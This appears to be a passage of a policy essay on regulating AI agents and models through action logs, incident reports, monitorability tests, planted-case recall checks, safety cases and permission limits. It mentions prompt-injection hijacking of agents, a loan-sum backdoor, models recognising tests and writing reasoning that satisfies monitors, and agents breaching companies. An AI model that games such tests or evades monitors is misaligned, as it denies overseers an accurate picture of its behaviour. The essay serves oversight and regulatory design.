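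Requirements for open-weight models depend heavily on timing, because nobody can recall a model after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists worst-case tests before release as a research priority, including tests on models deliberately retrained for harm. It also describes filtering dangerous material out of the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove later. It estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A regulator could use that time to find out what the closed models can do and decide which tests the next open release needs.

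### Logs, incident reports and notices

An action log lists every tool an agent used, with the time, the account and the result. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends relying on the logs of the systems the agent acts on. An inspector could check whether the agent's log is complete by picking 100 of the agent's payments at random from a bank's ledger and looking for each one in the log.

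Companies typically keep such records for 90 days, which may be too short. According to the same article, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. A victim who kept logs for 90 days would have had six days to save the evidence in the first case and would have been too late in the second. Six months, the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, would have been long enough in both cases.

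Before requiring incident reports, a regulator needs a common definition of an incident. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The attack on Hugging Face clearly qualifies. But TechRadar's contributor points out that the definition doesn't cover an agent that follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page, because the agent's actions then count as instructed. A regulator who adopted this definition would need a second category for hijacked agents.

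An outside auditor also can't find unreported incidents by reading a company's reports, but she can compare them with victims' complaints and the company's logs. The practices suggest that canaries could also provide evidence. A canary is bait, such as a fake password, that no legitimate task requires. If the auditor planted some, she could later check whether the company had reported every agent that used one.

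A notice of design changes would warn the regulator that a new model may be harder to monitor. Redwood Research proposes that outside evaluators verify a company's reports of opaque serial depth. The reports would cover any general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Evaluators wouldn't have to see the architecture, since they could interview employees and give them a way to report false figures. This approach could suit METR, which has no access to the architecture at Anthropic.

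Redwood Research notes that a company can also calculate depth before training starts, using the architecture, the training recipe and the intended settings. The company could therefore report an increase in depth before paying for the training run.

If OpenAI is right about the causes, a notice covering only changes in architecture would have missed most of Astra's decline in monitorability. The notice should therefore also cover changes in training, such as penalties for long reasoning or rewards that depend on what the reasoning contains. A ban on such rewards might go too far. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, says that training a model on its reasoning steps may prove to be the right approach even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

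### Published tests and planted cases

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. If regulators required scores from these evaluations, they would also need to know which monitor read the reasoning, how long the chains of thought were, and how well a monitor did with actions and outputs alone, because these details affect the scores. To check the scores, an outside evaluator could rerun some tasks and add others that the company had never seen.

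The test should cover more than written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Under this definition, a company whose model writes less could compensate with better records of the model's actions, and the test would show whether it had succeeded. AISI also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand how effective they are. That is a good reason for a law to require results and let companies choose the technique.

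To test a monitor's recall, someone plants bad cases and counts how many it catches. A monitor that catches 20 out of 20 could still miss up to about 14 per cent of similar cases. One that catches 190 out of 200 probably catches between 91 and 97 per cent. The company must also publish the false-positive rate.

How testers prepare the cases can matter more than how many there are. In an AISI study described in Thanh Niên's *Các bài kiểm tra an toàn AI Agent có thể tạo ra sự tin tưởng sai lệch*, one monitor's miss rate ranged from under 1 per cent to 22.7 per cent depending on how the cases were prepared. In the example of a million tasks with 630 bad ones, the monitor would miss at most 6 bad tasks at the lower rate and 143 at the higher one. A company that prepares all its own cases can therefore largely choose its score, so somebody else should prepare at least some of them. monika_j and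 Hobbhahn say evaluators should also check whether the monitor is trustworthy, since developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

### Safety cases and limits on use

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured arguments with a long history in safety-critical industries. A developer might claim that its coding agent can't release harmful code unnoticed. It would then have to show that every release passes through a monitor, that the monitor catches enough harmful changes, and that someone can stop a release in time. A reviewer looks for the weakest step. If weekend releases bypass the monitor, the argument fails even if the monitor's recall is excellent.

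*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that frontier developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It did not cover companies that only build products on such systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases internally and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before it went to customers. A company that writes and approves its own safety case has an interest in finding it convincing, so a regulator would need outside reviewers who could reject it.

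When evidence is missing, a regulator can limit what a system may do. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests that measurements of a monitor's performance could inform how much monitoring a powerful agent needs. The same measurements could determine the agent's permissions. An agent without a tested monitor, for example, might be allowed to read files but not change them. Limits on permissions are the easiest requirement to check, because an inspector can have the agent's account attempt a forbidden action and see whether the system blocks it.

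### Law, voluntary practice and proposals

In this table, "law" means the EU AI Act and the state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

| Duty | Law | Voluntary | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action logs | AI Act, for high-risk systems (Annex III uses from December 2027) | US practices of October 2026 | More logs from the systems that agents act on |
| Incident reports | AI Act for models with systemic risk; California now; New York from January 2027 | Sharing control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA | A Senate bill with a 72-hour deadline for big Pentagon AI suppliers |
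| Monitorability tests | No explicit duty | EU code of practice; OpenAI's own tests | Monitorability as a condition for more capable models |
| Notice of reduced monitorability | No explicit duty | Some disclosure in system cards | Verified reports of opaque serial depth |
| Recall on planted cases | No explicit duty | The US practices recommend attacking monitors to test them | Outside checks of coverage, detection and trust |
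| Safety cases | No explicit duty | OpenAI's internal process | Required documentation before frontier training continues |
| Limits where evidence is missing | None tied to a monitorability score | Narrow permissions under the US practices | Permissions that depend on test results |

Voluntary standards will probably expand before legal requirements do. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements, but that best practice could later inform formal standards. Inc. Russia reports that AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards, including one on monitoring, within weeks of a letter it sent to the British prime minister on 30 November. Such standards could still have legal effects under the EU AI Act, because they would make it harder for a company to argue that the Act's "state of the art" is unknown.

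### A bank's credit model

Suppose the bank in the loan example keeps its neural network. The bank can record every application, its score and the version of the network that produced the score, and an inspector can rerun a sample to confirm the scores. If the bank tells a refused applicant that lower debt payments would have changed the result, the inspector can check by rerunning the application with lower payments, but she can't check a ranked list of reasons from SHAP this way.

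A national supervisor could ask for these records before the AI Act's logging duties start to apply, if her existing powers allow it.

She could also ask the bank to train a readable model on the same data and disclose how much accuracy it would lose by switching to it. This is a version of Rudin's weaker rule, which is still a proposal. Suppose the network has an AUC of 0.750 and an additive model has 0.745. The network ranks 5 more pairs in every 1,000 correctly, so the bank would struggle to justify using a model whose reasons it can't fully state. If the difference were 35 pairs, as it was between boosted trees and logistic regression, the regulator would have a harder choice between more accurate lending and clearer reasons.

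Nobody can verify that the network has no backdoor triggered by one exact loan sum, but the bank can limit the damage with a fixed rule outside the network. Its payment software could block any loan that would push a customer's debt payments above half her income, whatever score the network gives her. The inspector can read this rule in a minute and test it with a few applications. Someone who knew the triggering sum might still get a loan that the bank would otherwise have refused, but only if her debt payments stayed within the limit.

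### A coding agent on a frontier reasoning model

Suppose a 40-person software company uses a coding agent built on another company's reasoning model. The agent edits code and runs tests, and the software company now wants it to send updates to customers without an employee's approval.

Only the model's developer can give notice of design changes or run probes on the activations, and it is best placed to test monitorability. California's law also requires the large developers it covers to report safety incidents. The software company controls the agent's permissions and its own server logs. It can give the agent a short-lived password for each task and require the developer, by contract, to report incidents promptly. Few laws require the company to do any of this. Writing software isn't in itself a high-risk use under the AI Act, and the October practices mainly address organisations that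 train and evaluate agents.

If an outside tester plants 200 harmful changes in the code and the monitor catches 190, the company might reasonably let the agent release updates, but only if the monitor checks each one before release, since customers may install an update within minutes. After this year's incidents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that relying only on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

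The developer then replaces the model with one that uses more loops, and discloses that the new model scored lower on monitorability tests. The tester repeats the 200 cases, and the monitor catches only 150. It now misses 50 harmful changes instead of 10, so if real harmful changes resemble the planted ones, they are five times as likely to get through. The agent loses permission to release updates until the company adds another check, such as human review of any code that handles passwords or payments, and shows that the checks together catch at least 190 of the 200 cases.

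Nobody has to determine whether the loops, the training or the model's greater ability caused the decline, and the regulator doesn't need to understand the architecture. But no test covers harmful changes that the tester didn't think of, so the company also needs a quick way to withdraw an update.

### Developers who optimise for the test

Once a score affects whether a company can sell its model, the company has a reason to train for the score. The model might then write reasoning that satisfies the monitor during the test but leaves out what matters in other situations. Models also recognise tests, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

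OpenAI also found that models that did better on its tests of respect for warnings tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. But models that thought a lot about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave best when it knows someone is testing it. A score can evidently be too low as well as too high, so a regulator shouldn't read it as the rate of misbehaviour in real use.

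A regulator can make the test harder to game by keeping some tasks secret, replacing them often and comparing the results with flags from real use. She could also forbid companies from rewarding a model for passing the monitor used in the test. These steps don't prevent gaming completely, so a bad score should be enough to restrict a model, but lifting the restrictions should require more than a good score.

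### Rules that go out of date

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how quickly a technical threshold can fail. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers by reasoning for longer first. A smaller version, o1-mini, did better than many leading models in mathematics and coding, but would almost certainly have been below the threshold.

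Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, the computation used to generate training data, and all later use of a model that keeps learning. Each question has several plausible answers, and a company whose model is near the threshold will prefer the answers that keep the model below it.

Duties tied to particular architectures could also become outdated. A rule about looped models would miss a new design that did just as much unreadable computation without a loop. Opaque serial depth is a more durable measure because officials can apply it to different architectures, but Redwood's researchers recommend it as a supplement to tests of monitorability. For a design that fits none of the rows, the regulator could begin with strict limits on use and relax them as the company shows that monitors work on it. The company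 introducing the design would then bear the burden of proof, and lawmakers wouldn't have to predict future designs.

OpenAI's latest proposal also relies on a measure that may not last. According to the Greek site InfoCom, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed an agreed level of capability. The criteria for passing the first level would focus on monitorability. The levels would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, as SB 1047 would have. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

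### Small firms

Regulators can place duties that need access to a model's internals on the companies that build frontier systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms do so, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. A company with 40 employees can't run 13 evaluations on a frontier model and shouldn't have to. A firm that only uses the model needs logs, narrow permissions and someone to receive alerts, much of which is ordinary computer security.

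Lawmakers could still spread the burden too widely. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This is sensible if each duty matches what the party controls, but it would be unreasonable to ask a small deployer for evidence that only the developer has.

Small developers that release open weights are a harder case. Testing copies of their models that have been retrained to cause harm takes specialist skill, and the largest companies would benefit if the cost of testing drove competitors out. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says many views about AI safety are sincere, but OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. The article cites a September report from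 Mozilla that put open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

A regulator can exempt models that are too weak to be dangerous, but can't safely exempt a highly capable model just because its developer is small. A criminal could do as much harm with it as with an equally capable model from a large company. A public institute could run the expensive tests for small developers.

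### Regulating procedures instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude from the failures of technical thresholds that laws on frontier AI should mainly cover large developers, identified for example by their annual spending on AI research. The rules would often concern the company's procedures and activities, and any rules about a model's properties would be part of this wider regime. Ball, who also wrote the essay on black boxes, has since joined OpenAI, according to Singer and colleagues' list of advisers. He made this argument before he joined, and the rules he proposes would subject OpenAI to closer supervision as a company.

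There is a good case for this approach. Dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when it is hardest to establish what a model can do, and a law about released products applies too late. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in an internal evaluation. Other risks, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems, don't depend on any particular model's properties. In a report covered in Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, the UK's Turing Institute similarly recommends verifying the people, organisations and processes around a model as well as the model itself.

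Such rules could draw on the October practices, which include having a policy for shutting down agents if a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, confirming that containment works before restarting them, and resuming training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. An inspector could test the shutdown policy in an afternoon, on this year's models or next year's, by switching off a monitor in a safe environment and timing how long the agents keep running.

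But a company can follow every procedure and still build a model that nobody can monitor. It also has some freedom to decide where its procedures apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's law and the AI Act, covers the company's released models, but internal use only in some cases, for risks from models circumventing oversight. Rules about companies also offer little help with the bank's credit model, which is the kind of narrow system that Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave out of their proposal.

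For frontier developers, the law could use procedures and tests together. It could identify the companies by their spending, require them to test their monitors, and specify what they must do when the results get worse. California has to make choices like these as it puts SB 53 into practice, including, according to Singer and colleagues, how detailed the companies' published frameworks should be. An official can't tell whether a company has kept a promise of "appropriate monitoring" unless its framework also names a minimum recall, the outside group that plants the test cases, and the permissions an agent loses when its monitor falls short.
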